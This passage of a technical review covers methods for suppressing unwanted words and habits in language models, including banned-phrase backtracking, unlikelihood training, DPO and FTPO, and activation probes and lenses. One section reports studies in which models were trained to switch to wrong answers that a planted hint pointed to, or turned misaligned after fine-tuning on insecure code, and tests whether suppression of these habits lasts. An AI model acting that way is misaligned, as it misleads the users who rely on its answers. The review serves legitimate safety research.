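A ban with backtracking is the best of these methods for a word that must never appear, as long as the list covers every form of the word. An instruction is less reliable but interferes less with the writing. Which of the two produces more valid descriptions depends on the model. If a leaked target also counts as a failure, Gemma succeeded on 96.4% of cards with backtracking and 91.2% with an instruction, while GPT-OSS-20B with reasoning succeeded on 87.1% with backtracking and 97.4% with an instruction. Reasoning lets a model plan a description around the forbidden words, whereas backtracking intervenes only after the model has written a forbidden word.

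It is hardest to stop a word without harming the task when the word has no good substitute. The clichés that Paech and colleagues removed are easy to replace, which helps to explain why a complete ban did not harm the writing. For other cases, their program has a strength setting *s* between 0 and 1. The program multiplies the probability of the unwanted string's first token by 10^(−10*s*), which is the same as subtracting about 23 × *s* from its logit.

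In one example, a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving while "tapestry" is on the list. The model starts to write "Tapestry", which has a probability of 0.99. The next most likely option, "Mural", has a probability of 0.0005. A strength of 0.2 lowers the probability of "Tapestry" to 0.0099. The program discards any token less than a tenth as probable as the leading one, so it drops "Mural" and the essay can mention tapestries. At a strength of 0.4, "Mural" would be about five times as probable as "Tapestry".

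The right strength therefore depends on how much the task needs the word. When Paech and colleagues tested this on Gemma 3 12B, a strength of 0.4 removed about 90% of the listed patterns from ordinary stories but still let the model use a listed phrase when the prompt explicitly asked for it three times. A setting like this suits a stylistic preference but not a word that must never appear, because the program lets the word through when the model is most likely to produce it.

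## Experiments on training a habit out of a model

Developers who train a model further to suppress a habit have one of two aims. Some want to lower P0, so that the model rarely produces the habitual output even when nobody has asked it not to. OpenAI had this aim when it removed the reward for goblins and filtered its training data. Others want to keep the default but make the model better at following instructions, so that it stops using em dashes for users who ask but not for others.

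Running the same prompts with and without the instruction shows which of these a training method has achieved, but not whether the habit is gone or only masked, in which case a little more training would bring it back. Training may also have replaced the habit with a new one.

### A penalty for each unwanted token

Training adjusts the weights to make a number called the loss as small as possible. In ordinary pretraining, the loss at each position is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. Nothing in this loss singles out particular tokens to avoid. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, added a penalty for that purpose:

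loss = −log p(next token) − α × sum of log(1 − p(c)) over all unwanted tokens c

The factor α sets the weight of the penalty. The table shows the penalty's effect on a single unwanted token when α is 1. The last column gives the slope of the penalty, which determines how strongly training lowers the token's logit.

| Probability of the unwanted token | Penalty | Downward push on its logit |
|---|---|---|
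| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 4.61 | 0.99 |

The penalty pushes down the token's logit with a strength equal to the token's probability, so the push fades as the token becomes rare. This protects the model from overtraining, but the push can become very weak before a habit with many opportunities is gone. For example, a dash that is rare at each position can still appear in many long texts. The penalty also raises the logits of the other tokens, most of all those that were already probable, so the replacement depends on the model's existing probabilities.

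Welleck and colleagues used the penalty against repetition. Under greedy decoding, models of the time often got stuck in loops, and one continued a list of languages with "Portuguese" dozens of times. The first version of the method penalised every token that had already appeared in the text, except the correct next one. This version used only human text, so the training data never included the model's own loops. In the second version, the model generated continuations of 100 tokens, and the loss penalised tokens that belonged to a repeated sequence.

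The second version reduced repetition more. In greedy continuations from a model trained on Wikipedia articles, 44.2% of four-word sequences were repeats, compared with 0.6% in human text. The first version reduced this to 28.3%, and 1,500 further training steps with the second reduced it to 5.8%. With beam search, which compares several candidate continuations, the rate fell from 52.3% to 1.3%. The model's perplexity on human text (a measure of prediction error) rose slightly, from 25.64 to 26.72. Human raters still preferred its continuations to the original model's in 82% of comparisons.

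Some repetition may have survived in a looser form. One continuation from the trained model describes a song verse by verse and twice writes that "the protagonist sings". Few of the continuation's four-word sequences repeat, so the measure hardly detects the pattern.

### Learning from a reply and its revision

A penalty on particular tokens lowers their P0. In *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) wanted a model that would avoid whatever subject the prompt named. They call the forbidden subject the "pink elephant" and the preferred subject the "grey elephant". For example, a chatbot for applicants to British universities should not bring up American universities.

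They built the training data in four steps:

1. GPT-4 proposed about 2,500 pairs of rival subjects, such as Nike and Adidas.
2. Another model, StableBeluga2-70B, wrote conversations in which the chatbot's last reply mentions the forbidden subject.
3. The same model criticised that reply and rewrote it without the subject.
4. A filter discarded conversations where the subject appeared too early or survived the revision.

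The resulting dataset has 162,000 conversations. The revision is better by design, so unlike in most preference training, no person or model has to judge which of two replies is better. The two replies differ mainly in whether they mention the forbidden subject.

Castricato and colleagues trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), whose loss for each pair is

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(revision) / q(revision)) − log(p(original) / q(original))])

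Here *p* is a reply's probability under the model in training, and *q* is its probability under a frozen copy of the model from before training. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.5, controls how far the model may move from the copy. At the start, *p* equals *q* and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the revision's probability and halves the original's, the loss falls to 0.41. It also falls to 0.41 if the revision becomes half as probable and the original an eighth as probable. The DPO loss depends only on how the revision's probability changes relative to the original's, so training can make even the preferred revision less likely.

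The test conversations used pairs of subjects that did not occur in training. The table gives the percentage of replies that mentioned the forbidden subject.

| Model | No instruction | Told to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes-7B | 33 | 36 |
| OpenHermes-7B after training | 34 | 17 |
| OpenHermes-13B | 34 | 34 |
| OpenHermes-13B after training | 34 | 15 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 33 | 25 |
| GPT-4 | 33 | 13 |

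Training made the instruction effective, where previously it had no effect or slightly increased mentions of the subject, but the models still mentioned the subject as often as before when the instruction was absent. All these models date from 2023 or earlier, but this is still a clear example of training a model to drop a default on request.

The 13-billion-parameter model still mentioned the subject nearly half as often as it did without the instruction. Some of those mentions may be harmless, because the user asks directly about the forbidden subject in part of the test, and GPT-4, which graded the replies, had to count any direct or indirect mention. For example, Castricato and colleagues praise a reply that begins "I am sorry, but I am not an expert in photography", but it could count as a violation because it names the subject.

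The gain carried over to new subjects but may not carry over to new kinds of habit. Every prompt named something to discuss instead, which probably made the task easier. Castricato and colleagues leave open whether the model could avoid a whole category or two subjects at once, and they did not test punctuation or formatting. Side effects were small. On MT-Bench, a test of chat quality, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 6.28 to 6.09, while the smaller model's score rose slightly.

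### Training clichés out of fiction

The backtracking program of Paech and colleagues removes overused phrases but slows the model down, so they also developed a way to train the same change into the weights. To find the phrases, they had each model write 2,000 stories and divided the frequency of every word and phrase by its frequency in human writing. In stories by Gemma 3 12B, the name "Elara" was 85,513 times as frequent as in human text. Such a ratio partly reflects how rare the name is in human writing, and it is a poor guide to how often a reader would see it. They required a pattern to occur in stories from at least three prompts, to keep a single story's characters off the list.

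The program also produces the training data. Whenever it backtracks, it saves the text so far, the token that began the forbidden phrase, and several plausible alternatives. For example, after "Once upon a time, Princess", the unwanted token might be "Elara" and the alternatives "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde". Each example therefore trains the model at the point where the habit begins and provides several replacements.

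Paech and colleagues call the training method final token preference optimization (FTPO). For each alternative, it computes

log(1 + e^(m − Δ))

where Δ is the alternative's logit minus the unwanted token's logit, and *m* is a margin, by default 2. If "Elara" is 3 logits ahead of "Nadia", the result is about 5. If "Nadia" is 1 logit ahead, the result is 1.3. Once "Nadia" is 2 logits ahead, and so about seven times as probable, it drops out of the loss. Two further terms penalise changes to the logits. One allows the unwanted token and its alternatives some free movement, and the other holds the rest of the vocabulary close to its original values.

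The table compares FTPO with DPO on Gemma 3 12B, using the same training pairs. GPT-5 rated writing quality out of 100, and Anthropic's Sonnet 4 scored stories of about 30,000 tokens.

| Training | Phrases on the list | Removed | Writing quality | Variety of words | Long stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0% | 67.8 | 100 | 51.3 |
| FTPO | 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 101 | 47.5 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 91 | 36.6 |
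| FTPO | 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 95 | 52.3 |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 74 | 26.9 |

FTPO removed more phrases than DPO and damaged the writing less. A higher β prevents most of DPO's damage, but DPO then removes fewer phrases. In a test with 1,000 phrases, DPO with β = 1 barely affected the long stories but removed only 74.7%, compared with 94.4% for FTPO. Only language models judged the writing, and Paech and colleagues call for human raters to repeat the comparison.

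The limits on FTPO were essential. With the default settings, training lowered the unwanted tokens' logits by 3.9 on average and raised those of the alternatives by 1.2. This shift would turn odds of 19 to 1 in favour of the unwanted token into about 9 to 1 against it. When Paech and colleagues effectively removed the margin, so that training kept widening the gap, the method eliminated 98% of the phrases, but writing quality fell to 19.6 and the model repeated single words. With much stricter limits, the method preserved quality but eliminated only 56% of the phrases.

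The training probably masks these habits more than it erases them. When training Gemma, Paech and colleagues froze all layers except the last five and the unembedding. Given the same text, the frozen layers compute exactly what they did before, so anything in them that favours "Elara" is still there. They also say the trained model can still use a listed phrase when a prompt demands it, which is useful in practice.

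New clichés could replace the old ones. Paech and colleagues' software can analyse the output again after the first ban and add any newly overused phrases to the ban list. However, the configuration they print for the 2,000-phrase list sets the number of additions to zero. The variety of words stayed close to its original level, so a few new clichés probably did not take over. The trained model's remaining overused phrases were also more like those of human authors than any other tested model's were.

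### When the ban spreads too far

A model can easily do without a phrase such as "voice barely above a whisper". In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) chose words with more legitimate uses and trained Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar.

Agarwal used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. For the fine-tuning, the model wrote recipes for 900 dishes, a program replaced each banned ingredient with a fixed substitute, and the model trained on the edited recipes. For the reinforcement learning, Agarwal used GRPO, in which a model writes several replies to the same prompt and training favours those that score above the group's average. The score, or reward, was the share of the five banned ingredients missing from the recipe. The last column of the table shows a variant with a different reward. All the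 tests used 100 new dishes.

| Test | Before training | Fixed substitutes | Reward for avoidance | Reward that depends on the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omits all five from its own ingredient list | 4% | 90% | 92% | 3% |
| Names at least one when asked what a chef would use | 93% | 36% | 14% | 91% |

Both main methods suppressed the ingredients, but the model also avoided them when answering questions about other cooks. The reward caused more of this unwanted avoidance, probably because it penalised the words in every context. The substitution method's training recipes contain asafoetida wherever the model had written garlic, so that method also teaches a new default.

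Agarwal describes the drop in the second row as a loss of knowledge. It could also be suppression, since a model that has learned never to write "butter" will fail the question about chefs even if it knows the answer. A yes-or-no question such as "Does hollandaise sauce traditionally contain butter?" would help distinguish them, because the model could answer without writing the word.

To make the ban selective, Agarwal gave the model one reward for avoiding the ingredients when asked what it would use, and another for including them when asked what a chef would use. Whenever one reward rose, the other fell, and the model ended up including the ingredients almost everywhere. Castricato and colleagues did succeed at selective training, using an explicit instruction in the prompt and 162,000 conversations. Agarwal's model had to learn the difference between "you" and "a chef" from 300 dishes,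 and Agarwal trained only a small set of added weights.

Stylistic habits raise the same problem, because most of them are sometimes appropriate. *Not X, but When* (2026), a study of the Mandarin version of "not X, but Y", separates substantive uses of the construction from unlicensed, redundant and defective ones. On this view, a tic is a failure to recognise when an expression is called for, so frequency alone is a poor measure of it. Training that only lowers the frequency could also remove the substantive uses, just as a filter on creature words would block legitimate mentions of frogs. The study also finds that both supervised fine-tuning and preference training tend to make the construction more frequent in open models, so developers may have to counteract the effects of their own later training.

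### Training a model to follow the context

Another approach is to weaken the model's reliance on familiar associations in general. Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) did this with classification tasks in *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*. A typical prompt shows several film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", and asks for the label of a new one. A model can answer without using the examples, because it has already learned what the labels mean. Wei and colleagues removed the instructions and replaced the labels with arbitrary ones such as "foo" and "bar". The model then had to infer from the examples which label belonged to which kind of review.

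The experiment used three sizes of Google's Flan-PaLM, and a further version of the middle size, all trained on 22 datasets with about 30,000 different labels. Training used the usual loss for predicting the right answer, with no separate penalty for the habitual output. The method's effect comes entirely from the data, in which the habitual association doesn't help the model predict the answer.

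The most relevant test used flipped labels, which did not occur in training. The examples in the prompt labelled favourable reviews "negative" and unfavourable ones "positive", and the model had to do the same. Before symbol tuning, the models scored far below chance because they kept using the labels' usual meanings. Afterwards, accuracy was 26.5 percentage points higher for the smallest model and 34.0 points higher for the largest.

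Even so, the average was not significantly better than random guessing. A rise from far below chance to about chance means the old association no longer dominates, but not that the model reliably follows the new one. The trained models did much better than chance on some datasets, so they probably still fell back on the usual meanings on others.

Models with only pretraining could follow flipped labels to some extent, but training on ordinary instructions had weakened this ability. Wei and colleagues conclude that symbol tuning restored it. The method also improved results on unrelated puzzles, such as working out a rule for transforming lists of numbers, where the smallest model gained 18.2 points. These gains show transfer to new tasks, though the puzzles involve no strong habit to overcome.

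Along with these gains, the smallest model got worse at ordinary tasks. When the prompt contained both instructions and the usual labels, its accuracy fell from 63.9% to 57.6%, while the larger models improved slightly. Mixing in ordinary instruction data might protect a small model's knowledge, but models were worse at following flipped labels when the mixture contained less symbol data.

Later work supports the need for some kind of training, at least in small models. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that small models could not reverse the meaning of labels from examples alone. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) tested a task where the model must answer "No" if a series of steps leads back to the starting point and "Yes" otherwise. Examples in the prompt worked poorly, and fine-tuning worked much better, especially when the training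 prompts also contained examples. This shows that a model can learn a reversed label, but because the fine-tuning adapts the model to a particular task, it doesn't show that the model will then follow other reversals.

Training on counterintuitive premises can also make a model rely too much on its prompt. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) fine-tuned models on questions that required them to combine a false premise with what they already knew. In a synthetic version of the task, the models quickly went from relying on their memory to relying too much on the prompt, and they did not learn to tell when the premise was relevant. Fine-tuning produced 100% accuracy on a control task with nothing to override, so the difficulty came from the conflict rather than from fine-tuning itself.

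### Whether the habit comes back

Developers often train a model further after suppressing a habit, for example to improve its mathematics. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) tested whether suppression lasts through such training. The habit was following cues in the prompt, and consistency training generally teaches a model to answer the same way with and without them. After 125 steps of harmless fine-tuning on instructions, the trained models followed cues more often again. The versions of Gemma lost 19% to 45% of their improvement.

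After fine-tuning, the models that had received consistency training followed cues more often, but so did the original model, which had received only the same fine-tuning. Once the researchers subtracted the original model's increase, every Gemma method's loss of effect was too small to distinguish from random variation. On Llama, one method may have lost a little more of its effect, but the estimate was uncertain. Without the original model as a control, the researchers could have mistaken a general effect of fine-tuning for the return of a suppressed habit.

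He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, studied two habits that they had trained into models. The first was choosing a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when a planted hint pointed to it. They measured how often a model switched to the hinted answer on questions it answered correctly without the hint. The habit training raised this rate from 26.1% to 70.3% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

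They then compared several ways to suppress the habit. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model on correct reasoning that ignored the hint, and GRPO rewarded it for correct answers. Their own method, PEARL, extends GRPO by making the model continue some replies from partway through a bad one. The opening might already mention the hint, for example, and the model is rewarded only if it still reaches the right answer. This trains the model to recover from the habit as well as to avoid starting it.

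The table shows the rates for GPT-OSS-20B after suppression, and after further training of suppressed models on one of two kinds of data.

| Method | After suppression | After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples | After 2,000 examples of the habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

Unrelated training roughly doubled the rate for all three methods, but the rate stayed well below the original model's 26.1%. Giving the original model the same training as a control, as the study of consistency training did, would show how much of the increase was the habit returning.

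The last column is harder to interpret, because 2,000 examples of a habit can teach it to a model that never had it. He et al. also used 2,000 examples, 80% of which contained a hint, to create the habit, and this raised the rate from 26.1% to 70.3%. If the training settings were comparable, the suppressed models relearned the habit less readily than the original model had learned it, which would be surprising if suppression had only masked the habit.

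PEARL's advantage was larger for the second habit. He and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on insecure code, which made 29.5% of its answers to unrelated questions harmful or otherwise misaligned. Supervised fine-tuning reduced this to 3.8%, but training on another 18,000 examples of insecure code raised the rate to 14.8%. After PEARL, the rate stayed below 2% throughout the same additional training. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, however, supervised fine-tuning held up better than PEARL when the model was trained on 2,000 examples of following hints.

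A low rate of unwanted replies can also hide serious damage to the model. He et al. tried gradient ascent, which reverses the usual loss to make the unwanted replies less probable. On Qwen3-4B, it reduced the rate of following hints to 0.6%, but the model then answered only 0.7% of questions with a hint correctly. One possible reason is that gradient ascent pushes down a token's logit by 1 − *p*, where *p* is the token's probability, so the push grows as the token becomes rarer. The push from the unlikelihood penalty is *p*, so it shrinks instead.

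Further training can remove a habit by accident. GRPO without any preparation failed to remove the habit from Qwen3-4B, leaving its rate at 74.8%. After training on the 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples, the rate was 5.2%. But He and colleagues had created the habit with a short round of fine-tuning, and a habit acquired over all of pretraining may be harder to remove.

A model's behaviour may also change well before its internal representations do. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on data that left out some of the rules they had learned. The models quickly stopped using those rules, but their representations changed slowly. The researchers then altered the loss so that it stopped pushing down a token once its logit was 8 below the highest. The models still used the omitted rules occasionally, but their representations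 changed at the same slow rate, so the continued pressure on the output was not the cause of the slow change. A developer who stops training as soon as the output looks right may leave most of the underlying representation in place.

*DETER* (2026), which studies medical knowledge rather than a verbal habit, compares suppressing material with never having learned it. One group of models never saw medical text in pretraining, a second had it suppressed during pretraining, and a third unlearned it afterwards by a method called RMU. The researchers measured how much fine-tuning on medical text each model needed to match one that had seen everything. At the largest size, about a billion parameters, models with suppression during pretraining needed 20 times as much fine-tuning as models that never saw the text. Models that unlearned it afterwards needed only about one and a half times as much.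 Early suppression can therefore both remove material and make the model resist relearning it. This is useful for dangerous knowledge, but for a matter of taste such as the em dash, it could make the habit difficult to restore if someone later wants it.

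## Detecting the suppressed output inside the model

Researchers read a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, to find out whether it still represents a word it has been stopped from producing. Finding some trace of a forbidden word is usually easy, because a prompt that forbids a word normally contains it. It is much harder to establish where the trace came from and whether it affects the reply.

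### Three ways to read activations

A linear probe is a small classifier that recognises one concept. To train it, researchers collect activations from texts that involve the concept and from similar texts that do not, and fit one weight for each number in the activation. For a new activation *h*, the probe computes

probe score = σ(w · h + b)

Here *w* · *h* multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the total into a value between 0 and 1. A total of 2 gives a score of 0.88, and a total of −2 gives 0.12.

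A probe detects only the concept someone trained it on, so it cannot reveal a habit that nobody suspected. It may also learn something that accompanies the concept instead of the concept itself. If most of the training texts about white bears mention snow, the probe might respond to any mention of snow. It can also miss a concept that the model represents but that no weighted sum of its activations can separate from others.

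The logit lens, which Rana used on forbidden words, needs no training. It applies the final rescaling step (norm) and the unembedding matrix *W* to a middle-layer activation:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(h))

The top tokens in the resulting list show which words the activation favours. The method assumes that every layer represents a word in the same direction in the residual stream. This is roughly true near the end of the model, but in earlier layers the lens often returns meaningless fragments, even if the model already represents the word in a different direction.

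Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this with the Jacobian lens, which they developed at Anthropic. They calculate how a tiny change in each number at a given layer would change each number in the final residual stream, both at the same token position and at later ones. Averaging these effects over 1,000 texts gives a matrix *J* for each layer:

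J = average of ∂(final residual stream) / ∂(residual stream at this layer)

Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

The logit lens is the special case in which *J* leaves *h* unchanged. Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers and the unembedding took the score for "orange" from the first. A middle layer stores "orange" in the second number, as (0, 3), and later layers add the second number to the first. Ignoring the rescaling, the logit lens gives "orange" a score of 0. *J* includes the later addition, so *J* × *h* is (3, 3) and "orange" scores 3. If later layers did this addition in only one context out of a hundred, averaging would reduce the score to 0.03.

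The Jacobian lens favours concepts that the model could put into words in many situations, and it can miss concepts that matter only in rare ones. It has one direction per token, so "blackmail" appears as "black", and a concept without a one-token name may not appear at all. The lens produces a list of words but doesn't show how they relate. Its readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

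*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects responses that Anthropic invited from outside researchers. One of these researchers, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, so the method is not limited to Anthropic's models. But Nanda expects the lens to miss some concepts and produce many false positives, and he would use it mainly to generate hypotheses. He also expects its errors to do more harm when researchers use its directions to change activations than when they only read activations.

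### Finding a concept and showing that the model uses it

A readout can be correct yet unrelated to the model's reply. Gurnee and colleagues gave passages in various languages to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and asked it to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages partway through. The language's name appeared in the Jacobian lens about equally often in all four tasks.

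They then replaced the activations' component along the "Spanish" direction with one along the "French" direction. The model now named the language as French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence. The readout was similar in all four tasks, but only two depended on it. A forbidden word in a readout is just as ambiguous, because the activity behind it might be making the model more likely to say the word, helping the model avoid it, or having no effect.

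The lens can also fail to show information that the model has. In another experiment, a past-tense sentence moved a probe for tense by six standard deviations, but the word "past" stayed far down the lens's list. The reverse happened when Gurnee and colleagues told the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was written in Python. "Python" rose sharply in the lens, but a probe for the code's actual language hardly moved. They had removed the lens's directions from these probes so that the two methods would not measure the same thing. If a word drops out of the lens after an instruction or further training, the model may therefore still have the underlying information.

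### A white bear in the prompt

In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) used probes to test whether a forbidden concept stays in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. They chose 17 concept categories, including weapons, religion and fraud, and wrote 136 requests that might bring one of them up. Each request came in five versions. The table shows what they added to one request, "Describe an arctic environment", and the results for replies across all concepts. Similarity measures how close a reply's meaning is to the concept.

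| Condition | Addition to the request | Replies counted | Replies naming the concept | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | None | 408 | 10.0% | 0.275 |
| Direct mention | Include white bear in the description. | 408 | 48.3% | 0.395 |
| Direct suppression | Do not mention white bear. | 375 | 0% | 0.284 |
| Indirect suppression | Do not mention or allude to a large white mammal living in arctic regions. | 380 | 0% | 0.282 |
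| Unrelated suppression | Do not mention flowers. | 408 | 12.3% | 0.299 |

Suppression apparently eliminated explicit mentions of the forbidden concept, but the probes still detected it. When Ramnauth and Scassellati averaged the activations over all token positions, the probe score in layer 1 was 0.16 without the concept and 0.79 when the prompt prohibited it. They conclude that an instruction can suppress a concept's expression while leaving much of its representation in place.

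The difficulty is that the average includes the positions where the prompt itself says "white bear". Their own results show how much this matters. In one analysis, they read only the positions associated with the concept:

| Layer | Absent | Direct suppression | Direct mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.219 | 0.802 | 0.802 |
| 4 | 0.073 | 0.883 | 0.873 |
| 16 | 0.260 | 0.829 | 0.895 |
| 32 | 0.258 | 0.846 | 0.870 |

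Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so layer 0 is presumably the residual stream before the first layer. No attention head has moved any information by then, so the vector for "bear" is the same whether the preceding words are "do not mention" or "include". The probe still scores 0.802 in both conditions because the word is present. Later layers raise the score only a little, and a model that ignored the prohibition could produce much the same scores.

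The indirect condition was meant to rule this out, since its prompts never name the concept. But "large white mammal" and "arctic regions" nearly define it, and a probe trained on sentences about polar bears could easily respond to the individual words. When Ramnauth and Scassellati repeated the indirect test on Mistral-7B, the largest difference from the absent condition was at layer 0, where the model has not yet combined the words of the description.

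Reading only the last token is a stricter test, because information about the bear can reach that position only if an attention head carries it there. The effect was smaller at this position. It peaked in layer 3, where the score was 0.667 under direct suppression and 0.389 without the concept, and mostly faded in deeper layers. Ramnauth and Scassellati suggest that the model briefly makes the concept more accessible while parsing the instruction, and that later layers weaken it again.

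Even the peak is hard to interpret. In the same layer, prompts that asked the model to *include* the concept scored only 0.366, lower than prompts that did not mention it at all. The wording may explain this. In the direct suppression example, "white bear" comes immediately before the final full stop, while in the direct mention example, "in the description" separates the two. If early layers mostly collect information from neighbouring words, the peak could reflect the concept's position in the sentence more than the prohibition.

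Attention patterns do not provide much support either. On average, attention to the concept's tokens was slightly lower when the model was told to avoid the concept than when it was told to include it. Attention was slightly higher than when the model was told to avoid something unrelated, but the difference was well within chance (p = 0.55). That second comparison had only seven pairs of prompts, so it could have missed a real difference. There were probably so few pairs because a prompt that forbids flowers, for example, rarely contains any words about a white bear.

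A few individual heads did attend more to the forbidden concept. The strongest, in layer 14, stood out in both comparisons, and its result in the comparison with direct mention was based on 129 pairs. It is therefore a reasonable candidate for a head that handles prohibitions. But attention alone doesn't show whether a head raises the word's score, lowers it, or does something unrelated.

### Whether the replies drifted towards the concept

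Ramnauth and Scassellati also argue that the forbidden concept influenced the replies. In matched comparisons, replies written under direct suppression were 0.012 more similar to the concept than replies to prompts that never mentioned it, a small effect (0.23 standard deviations). Asking for the concept outright raised similarity by 0.120, ten times as much. Some of the influence is easy to recognise, as when a model avoided the term "self-harm" but wrote about crisis management and safety planning.

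However, replies in the unrelated condition, which were written under an instruction to avoid something else, such as flowers, were more similar to the concept by 0.0115 than replies written under an instruction to avoid the concept itself. Compared with the unrelated condition, prohibiting the concept moved the text away from it, and the rise over the absent condition might come from adding any prohibition to the request.

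Neither comparison is quite fair, because Ramnauth and Scassellati excluded replies that named a forbidden concept from the suppression results but kept such replies in the other conditions. About an eighth of the replies under unrelated suppression named the concept, which probably raised that condition's average. If those replies scored only 0.09 higher than the rest, they would account for the entire gap of 0.0115. Excluding such replies from the absent condition would lower its average and make the drift of 0.012 look larger. Excluding them from all five conditions would give a much better estimate.

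The exclusion also casts doubt on the claim that suppression eliminated explicit mentions. The direct condition has 33 fewer replies than the absent one, and the indirect condition has 28 fewer. If the missing replies were excluded for mentioning the concept, the model mentioned it in about 8% and 7% of replies, compared with 10% when nothing forbade it. The instruction would then have had very little effect on what the model wrote.

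The study is therefore good evidence that a model retains information about the words in its prompt, which is unsurprising. It is only weak evidence that a forbidden concept stays active because it is forbidden. Ramnauth and Scassellati acknowledge that their results are correlational, and they did not find the stronger effect that the title suggests. Overall, the concept was easiest to detect after a request to include it, somewhat harder after a prohibition, and much harder when the prompt left it out.

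### Telling Claude to ignore citrus fruits

Gurnee and colleagues avoided part of this problem by reading activations on words unrelated to the concept. They had Claude models copy a sentence such as "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while following a second instruction, for example to concentrate on citrus fruits, and applied the Jacobian lens to the copied words. Partway through "crookedly", "orange" was the lens's top word in several of Sonnet 4.5's layers, although the model copied the sentence as usual. When the second instruction was to work out 3² − 2, the lens returned "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones.

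In a larger set of trials, the researchers counted how often the target reached the top of the lens's list at any layer and any copied token. Even a short sentence offers many chances for this to happen, but it almost never did when the prompt gave no instruction to think about or ignore the target, so chance cannot explain the results. Under "think about X", the target reached the top in a substantial share of trials, and tended to do so more often in larger models. Under "ignore X", it reached the top much less often, but still more often than with no instruction.

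Gurnee and colleagues compare this to the white bear effect in people, because telling the model to ignore a concept made the concept more likely to appear than giving no instruction. The comparison depends on the baseline, and their appendix includes a more informative one, in which prompts named the concept without any instruction about it. They also tested a more forceful prohibition, and used five to eight phrasings for each condition. The table summarises the pattern for concepts and arithmetic.

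| Condition | Typical wording | How often the target reached the top |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | | Almost never |
| Focus | "concentrate on X while you write" | Most often |
| Bare mention | X appears with no instruction | Nearly as often as under focus |
| Don't think | "whatever you do, do not think about X" | About as often as under bare mention |
| Ignore | "X is irrelevant to this task" | Well below bare mention, but above zero |

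Naming the concept explains most of its presence. "Do not think about X" had little effect compared with a bare mention, so there is no clear rebound, but the milder wording lowered the concept's presence in every model. This is evidence that a model can reduce its representation of a concept on request, at least in the part of its activations that the lens reads.

In a third task, Gurnee and colleagues asked models to keep track of the number of characters in each line of a text. The results were less clear and depended heavily on how they phrased the request. For Opus 4.5, the share of number readouts that matched the true width ranged from 14% to 56% across phrasings of the same positive instruction. A single wording is therefore a poor basis for claims about how well a model controls its activations.

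The experiment did not test whether the difference between "ignore" and "don't think" matters for writing prompts, because the models were copying a fixed sentence and had no reason to write the concept down. A useful follow-up would repeat Rana's one-word questions with "the word Paris is irrelevant here" in place of "do not use the word Paris" to see whether fewer replies contain "Paris". The gentler wording could backfire, because a model might take it as a comment on the question and answer as usual.

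### The word "damn"

In another version of the experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 not to think about the Golden Gate Bridge while it copied the sentence, and the lens returned "bridge" and also "damn". They repeated this with 40 concepts, and the concept still reached the lens's top five words at some point in nearly every trial.

In trials with a prohibition, words beginning with "fail" reached the top five 93% of the time in the post-trained model and "damn" 82% of the time, compared with 17% and 30% in the base model. Neither appeared in either model when the instruction was to think about the concept. These readouts therefore depend on the prohibition, and post-training makes them much more common.

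Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, suggests that Claude notices when its control fails. In the research paper, Gurnee and colleagues call this interpretation speculative because they did not show that the failure causes the words to appear. The instruction alone might cause them, since a text that begins "whatever you do, do not think about" something often goes on to describe someone failing. Post-training may have strengthened that association.

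Suppression failed almost every time, so the experiment had practically no successes to compare with the failures. The "ignore" wordings could provide some. If "damn" appeared only in trials where the concept also appeared, the case for self-monitoring would be considerably stronger. It would also help to separate the two readouts. In the external commentary, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache note that several words in a readout may be facets of a single object or scene. "Damn", "failure" and "bridge" could likewise be parts of one representation of a forbidden thought, rather than a concept and a separate reaction to it.

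### Concepts that the prompt does not name

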